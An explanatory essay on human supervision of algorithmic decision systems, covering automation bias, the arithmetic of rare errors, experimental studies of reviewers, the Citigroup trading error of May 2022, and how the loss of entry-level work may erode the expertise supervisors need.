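# Human supervision of algorithmic decisions and the training of the people who supervise

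## How organisations hand decisions to algorithms and what the supervisor is for

An algorithmic decision system is software that applies a fixed or learned rule to data to make or recommend a decision about a case. Banks use such systems to approve credit, employers to sort applicants, welfare offices to judge who qualifies for a benefit, and investment firms to pick portfolios. Some of the outputs are wrong, and organisations usually appoint a supervisor to notice and correct them, either by reviewing cases or by monitoring the running system.

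Official and academic writing mostly calls this work "human oversight". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The aim of intervening varies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, lists three aims in rising order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, spotting and overriding bad outputs, and having person and software together do better than either would alone, which also requires the person to leave correct outputs unchanged.

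### One recommendation, step by step

A hypothetical firm advises private clients on their investments. Its software issues 10,000 recommendations a year, and three reviewers are responsible for their quality.

A 43-year-old client with €60,000 to invest fills in the firm's online form. The software converts her answers into points: up to 40 for how long the money can stay invested, up to 30 for her willingness to accept losses, and up to 30 for her income and reserves. She plans to retire in 22 years, which earns her 35 points. Her other answers earn 18 and 17, for a total of 70. The firm has set the thresholds so that clients who score below 45 get a cautious portfolio with a fifth of the money in shares, those from 45 to 64 get a balanced one, and those at 65 or above get a growth portfolio with four fifths in shares. The software therefore recommends the growth portfolio to her and buys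 the funds once she accepts.

The advice is bad even though every step ran as designed. In the form's comment box, the client wrote that she wants €50,000 of this money in two years for the deposit on a flat. But the form assumes that she needs the money when she retires, and the comment does not affect the score. With a two-year horizon she might have earned 5 points instead of 35, scored 40, and received the cautious portfolio. If shares then fell by 30 per cent while everything else held its value, the growth portfolio would shrink to €45,600, too little for the deposit, and the cautious one would still hold €56,400.

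This error came in with the data, but errors can also arise later if a weight in the score is wrong, a threshold is set wrongly, or the software buys the wrong fund. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) insists on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. A reviewer who sees only the finished portfolio cannot easily tell which step went wrong.

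Real systems work in much the same way. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe the system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters look for candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. A model scores how well the text of a CV matches the text of a job advertisement, and the system shows the recruiter a list of the highest-ranked CVs instead of applying a fixed threshold. The recruiter can work through the list, skip it, or search by hand as well, and then decides whom to contact.

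### Support, automation and kinds of rule

In decision support, software recommends and a person decides, as with Jobindex's recommender or a judge who reads a risk score before ruling on parole. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect without anyone at the organisation deciding the case. The invented firm's advice counts as automated because the recommendation goes straight to the client, even though she can refuse it. If the same portfolio went to a human adviser who then chose what to tell her, the same software would count as decision support.

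The distinction between automated recommendations and automated decisions is not always clear. If staff accept an output mainly because the system produced it, a habit known as automation bias, the EDPS considers the result equivalent to an automated decision. Some authors, including Wagner (2019), call such arrangements "quasi-automation". Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to supervise it accordingly.

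Systems also differ in where their rules come from, which affects what a supervisor can inspect. The firm's points table is a rule-based system. Someone wrote its rules, so a careful reader could find the problem with the retirement date before any client used the form. A learned model derives its rules from past examples. Jobindex trained its recommender on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, and the result is a large set of numerical weights, with no written rules that a reviewer could correct. To find its faults, people mostly have to compare its outputs with what happened afterwards.

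An agent built on a language model, a model trained to produce text, goes further and chooses its own steps. At the advice firm, it might read the client's file, ask her a follow-up question, compare funds, write the letter and place the order. It might well pick up the remark about the flat, but it might also misread it or make a mistake at a step nobody had thought to check, so the supervisor now has to judge the whole series of actions. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the supervisor of such a system has to prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and the supervisor's responses may also be used to train the model.

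### Four forms of supervision

A supervisor can approve each case, monitor the system as it runs, audit it afterwards, or set its rules beforehand. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these roles by what happens if the supervisor does nothing. If every case needs approval, no decision goes out, and the supervisor is usually called a "human in the loop". In the other roles, the system carries on by default and the supervisor can redirect it, which is called "human on the loop". The difference can look slight. On a widely used scale of automation, one level has the computer act if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux count the first as in the loop and the second as on the loop.

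At the advice firm the four forms would work roughly as follows.

| Form of supervision | What the reviewer does | Errors within reach | When the correction comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | Reads the form and the portfolio and signs off | A wrong recommendation to one client, if the file shows it | Before the client receives it |
| Monitoring the running system | Watches counts and alerts and can halt the release | Sudden faults, such as a jump in growth portfolios; single cases only if something flags them | Minutes or hours after the fault begins, and in time only for recommendations not yet sent |
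| Auditing afterwards | Rereads a sample and compares results across groups of clients | Recurring flaws, slow drift, unequal treatment of groups | Days to months later, mainly to the benefit of future clients |
| Setting rules beforehand | Fixes limits, such as a cap on shares for money needed within three years | Whole classes of error that someone foresaw | Before the first case, with no effect on errors nobody foresaw |

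The firm issues 10,000 recommendations over 50 working weeks, or 40 a day. If the three reviewers had to approve every one, each would handle about 13 a day and could spend a little over half an hour on each file, provided they did nothing else. If they instead audited a random 5 per cent, they would check ten files a week. If the flaw with the retirement date affects one client in a hundred, a flawed case would appear in that sample about once in ten weeks. By then the firm would have sent out 2,000 recommendations, about 20 of them flawed, even if the reviewer recognised the flaw on first seeing it.

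A supervisor who approves every case can still miss faults that show up only across many cases. If a model gives women slightly more cautious portfolios than men with the same finances, no single file may look wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time oversight. In the systemic layer, developers or auditors look at results pooled over days or weeks. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. Staff can pass cases between layers, so a reviewer who keeps seeing the same fault can report it to someone able to change the system.

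People who supervise AI agents do more of their work before and after the agent acts, because its steps may be too fast and too numerous to follow live. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides running an agent into specification, action and inspection, and places most of the useful human work in the first and last. People set limits, let the agent act, look at what it did and revise the limits.

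Baum and Laux would reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared and able to intervene. In their view, someone who must click "approve" before anything can happen is a component of the process, and clicking without judgement is not oversight. The word "supervisor" covers both positions, since organisations expect people in either to stop errors, but the warning about approving without judgement still applies.

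*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective supervision from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and co-authors. The supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. An organisation can grant the power in an afternoon by changing a permission. The knowledge, on which the rest of this argument depends, takes far longer to acquire.

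### The argument in five premises

The worry about supervision and training comes down to a single argument.

1. Organisations and laws rely on people to catch the errors of automated systems.
2. Catching the errors that matter takes independent expertise, and more of it as decisions grow complex.
3. People acquire that expertise largely through entry-level work, the routine analytical and professional tasks of their first years in an occupation.
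4. Automation removes that work, or empties it of practice.
5. Nothing else replaces the practice in time.

The conclusion is that competent supervisors become scarcer as the need for them grows. The growing need follows from premises 1 and 2, and the scarcity follows from premises 3 to 5.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the supply side a mathematical form under the name "Missing Junior Loop". They treat expertise as a stock that practice fills and time drains. In simplified notation:

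change in S = δ · E^γ · (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d · S

S is the stock of expertise, and E, W and P are the time people spend on education, routine work and simulated practice. The fidelity σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well simulation substitutes for real work. The weight γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much expertise comes from theory rather than practice. The factor δ scales the whole inflow of expertise, and d is the rate at which expertise is lost. If automation reduces W to zero and nobody practises in simulation, the inflow is zero however much time people spend in education, and the stock shrinks. At a hypothetical loss rate of 10 per cent a year, half of it would be gone in about seven years.

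Multiplying education by practice means assuming that education without practice adds nothing to expertise, which is a much stronger claim than the ordinary belief that practice helps. The equation is a precise statement of premise 3, but it is not an independent reason to accept it.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) extends this reasoning to the cost of checking. If fewer juniors gain deep experience, fewer people can evaluate work, each check costs more, and organisations may stop checking in fields where they still do it today.

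This argument fails if any one of its premises is false, though supervisors might still become scarce for some other reason.

Premise 1 would fail if the protection actually came from other safeguards. The advice firm might rely on automated tests, a complaints desk and compensation, and keep its reviewers only for appearances. A shortage of good reviewers would then do its clients little harm. Not every system needs close supervision, either. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for robust and formal processes where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

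The case of the client with the flat is a problem for premise 2, because catching the error takes careful reading but little knowledge of finance. If most harmful errors were like hers, a checklist and a few weeks of instruction would be enough. Besides experts in the field, Faas and colleagues mention supervisors trained specifically to detect the failures of AI systems. These supervisors might not need to have done the work themselves.

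Premise 3 fails if courses teach most of what a supervisor uses, which means γ in the equation is close to one. Premise 4, which is about jobs, fails only if juniors keep the work and still do the thinking in it. Firms may go on hiring juniors who now do little but forward the software's output, in which case the headcount would hold steady but the juniors would no longer get the practice.

Premise 5 faces the most direct challenges. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a career ladder for call centres that runs from voice agent through escalation specialist, quality evaluator and designer of AI conversations to operations supervisor. Juniors practise on AI output instead of raw calls. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such ladders. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) study what they call verification capacity,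 the ability of an organisation's staff to detect a specified error without the automated check they normally use. They point out that an organisation can keep this capacity without keeping every task through which people first learned it, since simulations or set exercises may serve instead. They add that training that starts only after the trouble has appeared cannot protect decisions made before it takes effect.

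## Why people supervise reliable systems badly

The argument about training depends on the assumption that a competent supervisor will catch errors. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have doubted this for more than forty years, even when the supervisor is experienced. If reviewers miss errors because their attention lapses, or because objecting is rarely worthwhile, training more experts will help less than hoped.

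### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about the people who supervise automated industrial processes. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. But even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens.

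The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer works faster and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether a result looks acceptable. But if engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also warned that operators lose skills they no longer use. The chief irony is that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator, who must handle the failures that its designers could not.

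The argument about speed applies best to fast systems, such as a trading algorithm that can place many orders before anyone has diagnosed a fault. But checking a decision can be much easier than making it. A reviewer at the invented advice firm has half an hour for each file, and she doesn't need to out-calculate the software to notice that a client wants her money back in two years. The argument about attention applies better to offices, because someone who reads 13 sound recommendations a day for months is also watching a display on which very little happens.

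### Complacency, bias, diffidence and aversion

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors applied this research to machine learning in 2019. They used the term "control problem" for the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant on it or too unsure of themselves to object. Reliability is essential to the definition because people who monitor a system that often fails generally catch more of its failures.

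Complacency means checking less because the system has usually been right. A bank officer who countersigns loan approvals opens every file in her first month. By the sixth month she has found nothing wrong and other work is piling up, so she opens one file in ten and signs the rest without opening them.

Automation bias makes people miss problems that the system did not flag, and it can also make them accept a wrong output despite evidence in plain view. For example, a recruiter might read a CV that shows eleven years of managing building sites, but still reject the candidate because the screening software misread the job titles and marked him as unqualified.

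People show undue diffidence when they spot an error but defer to the system anyway. A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, might work out that a family qualifies for support after the software has rejected its claim. She trusts her own calculation but lets the rejection stand because she supposes the software has data she lacks. Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* that staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, felt similarly tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match the model's.

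These failures need different remedies. The bank officer needs a reason to open the files. Training might help the recruiter weigh a CV against a score, but it would do little for the caseworker. She already has the right answer and needs to be able to object without suffering for it if she is wrong.

People also trust reliable systems too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. An adviser who finds that the firm's software ignored one client's plan to buy a flat might start rejecting its sound recommendations too.

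### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even a conscientious reviewer has reason to stop objecting once errors become rare. Suppose the firm's reviewers together check all 10,000 recommendations in a year. They catch 60 per cent of the wrong outputs (the detection rate) and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate).

| | 1% of outputs wrong | 0.1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
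| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 9 | about 1 in 84 |

The reviewers in both columns are equally skilled and careful. In the second column, each of the three raises about 168 objections a year, of which about two are correct. Every false alarm makes work for a colleague, who will probably complain, while a missed error usually has no consequence for the reviewer, at least until a client finds out. A sensible person learns from this feedback to object less.

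An employer can make this worse by grading reviewers on how often their verdicts are right. If the system is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9 per cent of the time and scores higher than the diligent reviewers, who are right 95 per cent of the time.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that this kind of grading mixes up. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold is how much evidence the person wants before objecting. Sensitivity, written d′, has a simple formula:

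d′ = Z(detection rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the firm's reviewers, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. If they tire of complaints and demand more evidence before flagging an output, so that they wrongly flag only 1 per cent of correct outputs, they would detect 33 per cent of errors with the same sensitivity. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, they would then raise about 100 false alarms instead of 500 and catch three errors instead of six.

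To cut false alarms to 1 per cent and still catch 60 per cent of errors, supervisors would need to be better at the work, with a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish errors from correct decisions) of about 2.6. Expertise therefore helps with rare errors, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep quiet.

For the clients, following up 84 flags may be worthwhile if it catches one error. If each follow-up costs €50, the total is €4,200, which is less than the €10,800 gap between the two portfolios after a 30 per cent fall in shares in the case of the client who wanted to buy a flat. But the clients get the benefit, while the reviewer has to put up with the irritated colleagues.

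### What experiments have found

People miss errors even when errors are common. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

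Participants caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. To judge one correct suggestion, they had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent judged it correctly.

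Participants seem more likely to have missed these errors through lack of knowledge than through lack of effort, since they spent 55 seconds on average both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. Long experience of a reliable system cannot explain the misses, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. This gives some support to the premise that catching difficult errors takes expertise.

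The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms than the others. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, but the difference disappeared after controlling for other factors. The extra work apparently raised people's threshold for rejecting a suggestion without making them more or less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to justify in writing each credit recommendation they rejected. The question is still open, and it matters for any bank that makes its staff explain overrides but not approvals.

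Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which is evidence against a strong form of the aversion that Dietvorst and his co-authors described, at least in a short task. But people who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. Every participant saw suggestions, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

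Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, did include a group without assistance. Their 290 British participants judged in 20 puzzles whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with accuracy set at 70 per cent. These participants accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone. Their threshold was 0.19 lower on the z scale, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. For someone who wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false themes, a drop of 0.34 would raise that figure to nearly 10 per cent if their ability to tell true themes from false ones stayed the same.

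Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so an employer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed a difference. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different from other participants'. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. However, their experts were members of the public who knew more about this sort of puzzle. Professionals with years of practice and a reputation to protect might behave differently.

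An earlier experiment with professionals had a similar result. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of varying quality and described some of them as "falling asleep at the wheel". According to Kaya and Bogers's summary, experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with the higher-quality AI. This fits the idea that people relax when the system is good, and experience evidently didn't prevent it.

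Kaya and Bogers found more hopeful results in their own study of the Danish job portal Jobindex. They compared how often recruiters contacted women and men relative to the numbers available in the CV database, so that a ratio of 1 means parity. Over 27 months and 58,765 recruiting jobs, the ratio was 0.70 for the candidates at the top of the software's list and 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and did their own searches. When recruiters looked at the list and then searched as well, it was 0.85. Most of the gain came from the later searches. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates contacted straight from the list and 0.88 among those found afterwards.

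Recruiters chose when to look at the list, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. The ratio also measures only equal treatment, not whether the candidates suited the jobs. Still, the arrangement avoids much of what Bainbridge warned about, because the recruiters had their own search to do and were not just waiting for the software to fail.

Few experiments can show complacency building up over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using a system. They propose splitting the total effect into an immediate effect, on people who use the tool for the first time, and a habituation effect from repeated use. If a tool helps new users catch five more errors in a hundred,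 but habituation then makes them miss eight more, the total effect is a loss of three, yet a trial that tested only new users would report a gain.

Many trials switch the assistance on and off at random from case to case. This doesn't measure the effect of long-term use, because the people who judge the unassisted cases have already grown used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose having different people start and stop using it at different times. Until more researchers do this, the evidence for long-run complacency in offices will come largely from studies of aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control.

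### The Citigroup order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm, and each described what happened next in a *Final Notice* (2024).

The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a figure that normally showed the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the software had used a price of minus 1, so the figure was −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

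At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the top 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of them reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, including one about the total value of the basket. That warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because market data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

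The staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none. As the orders went out, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why European markets were falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email at 09:31.

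By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader had opened a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's booking, and saw a position of minus $800 million instead of about plus $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, after the algorithm had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million.

The trader showed automation bias by trusting one wrong figure over several correct ones, although the original mistake was the trader's own and not the system's. Habit may explain why the trader clicked through the warnings, since anyone who has dismissed many harmless pop-ups will probably read the next one less carefully. The regulators put more of the blame on the pop-up's design. The Financial Conduct Authority said that a good pop-up makes a trader pause and review the order, and this one mixed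 hard and soft warnings in a list that nobody had to read.

Traders forced to scroll through all 711 lines would probably have learned to scroll quickly rather than read them. One line showing the order's total value would have been more useful, and a hard limit would have been more useful still. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013. The same block in London would have stopped the whole order, and the firm introduced one there eleven days after the incident.

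The case partly supports and partly weakens the argument about supervisors. The best protection would have been a rule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on anyone being alert on the day. But there was no such rule, and the incident ended because a person looked at an independent figure and knew enough to see that it was wrong.

### Does a much better system still need a supervisor?

Zerilli and his co-authors draw a strict conclusion from the research on complacency. With narrow exceptions, they would keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are much better than people at the task. They offer three remedies for the control problem:

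- use a system that is plainly imperfect, so that people stay alert
- automate only parts of a decision and leave people with real work to do
- wait until the system is nearly perfect.

Deliberately using a worse system is rarely worthwhile. When the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the advice firm's reviewers miss 40 errors a year. If it were wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would have to catch 92 per cent of its errors to miss only 40. Zerilli and his co-authors recommend such systems mainly where they add something that people lack, such as patterns from very large databases, and urge caution even then.

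Dividing decisions between software and staff looks more promising. One example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. In 2018 it planned to let software accept simple claims and pass the rest to staff. The software could not refuse anyone, so its mistakes would cost the corporation money but would not wrongly deprive an injured person of cover. Staff would spend their time on claims that needed judgement and would not have to watch a stream of correct outputs.

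The advice to wait conflates being better than people with being nearly perfect. Zerilli and his co-authors cite software that predicted rulings of the US Supreme Court with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for 83 legal experts. The software is still wrong in a quarter of cases, so a complacent supervisor would let many errors through.

When a system really is close to perfect, a supervisor with the power to overrule it can do harm. Suppose the advice firm's software has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and every flag replaces its recommendation with the reviewer's own. The reviewers would correct at most six of the ten errors and replace about 500 sound recommendations, some of them with worse ones. Zerilli and his co-authors are right that, for routine cases, such a system is better left alone, or at least that reviewers should only be able to ask for a second look.

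The firm would still need people to establish that the error rate really is 0.1 per cent. If auditors check 3,000 random recommendations and find no error, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. At half an hour each, the checks take 1,500 hours. That level of confidence assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 60 per cent, they need to check about 5,000 recommendations to reach it.

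The figure also holds only while conditions stay the same. The Citigroup screen normally showed the right value, but not after a data feed failed. Someone has to notice when the inputs, the clients or the market no longer resemble those the firm measured the system on, and be able to stop the system. Clients who dispute a decision need someone who can reopen it. These tasks require knowledge of the work, though they may take fewer people than reading every file.

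### Judging first, and planted errors

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", their term for design features that push people to think before they accept an answer, can reduce over-reliance. Benk and Miller tested a related design, in which participants could explore the evidence but never saw a recommendation. These participants' thresholds did not differ significantly from those of people who worked alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate overall.

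If the same ratio held at the advice firm, the three reviewers could handle about 24 of the day's 40 files. Zerilli and his co-authors also object that telling people to judge first comes close to telling them not to use the system. And when the system judges much better than the reviewer, most disagreements will be the reviewer's mistakes. It therefore makes more sense for reviewers to judge first on a random sample of files, or on the kinds of cases they are known to judge well, than on all 10,000.

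Adding a second reviewer and holding reviewers accountable are also common safeguards, but their record is mixed. Two reviewers who each independently caught 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent, but people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort. Accountability may help more. Linda Skitka and her co-authors found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, although researchers who later reviewed the evidence did not consider this conclusive.

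An employer can also plant errors, which Zerilli and his co-authors call "catch trials". Suppose the advice firm adds 200 invented files with known errors to the 10,000 real ones, of which ten are wrong. At the same detection rate, the reviewers catch 120 planted errors and six real ones. About one flag in five is now right instead of one in 84, which is often enough to keep people objecting. The firm can also estimate its reviewers' detection rate to within about seven percentage points, which it could not do from ten real errors a year.

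Zerilli and his co-authors consider planting errors in the files reviewers check promising, but want more research before anyone recommends it widely. The choice of errors matters a great deal, because the crowdworkers Beck and colleagues tested were far better at catching simple slips than errors of understanding. A firm that planted only mixed-up digits would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch, and would train them to look for mixed-up digits. To plant realistic errors of understanding, it needs someone who knows the work well enough to invent them. Before the advice reaches anyone, the firm must also remove every planted file that its reviewers approved.

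## What makes a decision hard to check

Tired reviewers miss errors of every kind, but even alert reviewers miss some, as Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers did when they had to apply definitions. Premise 2 is that catching such errors takes expertise, and that more complex decisions require more of it. How far this is true depends on the complexity of the decision and on other features of it.

### Five properties of a checkable decision

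How easily someone can check a decision depends mainly on five properties:

- How much checking costs compared with producing. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes most people several minutes with a calculator. Confirming that 89 times 97 gives 8,633 takes seconds.
- How soon the outcome shows. A supplier who gets too little money complains within weeks, but a pension plan may take 20 years to disappoint.
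- How noisy the outcome is, meaning how much of it comes down to luck. A sound borrower can lose her job and default, and a reckless one can repay.
- Whether competent people agree on what a correct answer would be.
- Whether the checker has evidence that the system lacked, as a reviewer does who reads the comment box that the advice firm's software ignores.

Office work is rarely as easy to check as arithmetic. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write test tasks from their own work and compare the results of AI models with those of human experts. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, about a quarter as long, to review a result, according to figures Lijo cites in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). Experts agreed with each other's verdicts only 71 per cent of the time. Ordinary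 office work may well be harder to check, because the test tasks came with full instructions and left out work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down.

The table scores four decisions on the five properties. The scores are rough judgements, not measurements.

| | Invoice match | Loan refusal | Company valuation | Multi-year strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
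| Cost of checking | Middling: the checker repeats the comparison, but it takes a minute | Middling: rereading a file is quicker than assembling it | Hard: the sums are quick to check, the assumptions are not | Hard: the checker has to work out the alternatives |
| Speed of the outcome | Easy: days or weeks | Hard: never, because the bank doesn't lend | Hard: months or years, if anyone buys the company | Hard: years |
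| Noise | Easy: very little | Hard: one borrower's luck says little about a risk estimate | Hard: prices move for many other reasons | Hard: one attempt, with nothing to compare it to |
| Agreed answer | Easy: the amounts match or they don't | Middling: agreement on the bank's rules, less on the applicant's prospects | Middling: experts accept a range | Hard: people want different things |
| Extra evidence | Easy: the warehouse can confirm the delivery | Easy, if someone asks the applicant | Middling: knowledge of the trade and the managers | Middling: knowledge of what staff and customers will accept |

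The loan refusal is simple and routine, but its outcome is the hardest of the four to observe. A bank that lends to someone who won't repay eventually sees the default, but if it turns away someone who would have repaid, no evidence of the mistake reaches the software or the supervisor. A reviewer needs little expertise to confirm that the refusal followed the bank's rules, but has no direct way to find out whether those rules are good.

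Some parts of a valuation are easy to check and others are hard. One common method divides next year's cash by the return that investors require minus the rate of growth. If a company will bring in €2 million next year, investors require 9 per cent and the cash grows by 3 per cent a year, the company is worth 2 / (0.09 − 0.03), or about €33 million. At 4 per cent growth it is worth €40 million. Anyone can check the division, but a reviewer needs some knowledge of the lift industry to judge whether 4 per cent is plausible for a regional lift maker.

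When outcomes are slow and noisy, as they are for strategies and investments, it is also hard to tell whether a checker is good or only confident.

### Complexity and consequence

A decision is complex if it involves many steps, facts and considerations, and consequential if a mistake does a lot of harm. Decisions are often both, since people with a lot of money tend to have complicated affairs. Supervisors catch a smaller share of errors in a given time when decisions are complex, and they need to catch a larger share when decisions are consequential.

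*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists complexity and criticality as separate properties of a task. Citigroup's mistaken order was consequential but simple to check, since one glance at the right total would have exposed it. Planning delivery routes for an office-supplies firm is complex, but a mistake wastes only some diesel. The paper also lists reversibility, which is higher for a draft email than for a completed trade.

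Lijo's model of checking makes it possible to put numbers on this. He treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises steeply at first and then levels off:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the time spent checking a file, and κ is the average time it takes to find an error when the file contains one. Suppose the advice firm's three reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors if they spend 3 minutes on each file. They need 500 hours a year to check 10,000 files, and they have about 6,000 hours between them. The firm then starts to advise on pensions, rental property and inheritance, and the reviewers need 20 minutes a file to catch the same 60 per cent, or about 3,300 hours a year. If the managers still allow only 3 minutes a file, the reviewers catch 13 per cent of errors.

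The sums at stake have probably grown as well, so the managers might now want to catch 90 per cent of errors.

| | To catch 60% of errors | To catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple files | 3 minutes each, 500 hours a year | 7.5 minutes each, about 1,250 hours |
| Complex files | 20 minutes each, about 3,300 hours | 50 minutes each, about 8,400 hours |

The reviewers can manage greater complexity or greater consequence, but both together take more hours than they have.

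The formula overstates the benefit of extra time, because it implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find every error. The crowdworkers who misunderstood the definitions would not have done much better with another hour. Expertise can make κ smaller, and reviewers cannot find some errors without it.

Complexity can make a decision take so long to check that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only if the system's error rate exceeds κ / (c − R), where κ is the time a check takes, c is the loss from a missed error and R is the time needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, all measured in minutes of work. Suppose a minute of a reviewer's time costs €1, a missed error costs the client €10,800 and a repair takes 20 minutes. The threshold is then about 0.03 per cent for the simple files and 0.2 per cent for the complex ones. If the error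 rate is 0.1 per cent for both, the firm should check only the simple files, although in practice the software would probably make more mistakes on the complex ones.

Lijo also weighs errors against time saved in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors, who gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of the consultants who worked alone, 84.5 per cent got it right, in 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 per cent got it right. The help saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added about 25 wrong answers per hundred. It therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct, and few clients who act on a consultant's advice could undo it that quickly.

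### When an agent does the whole job

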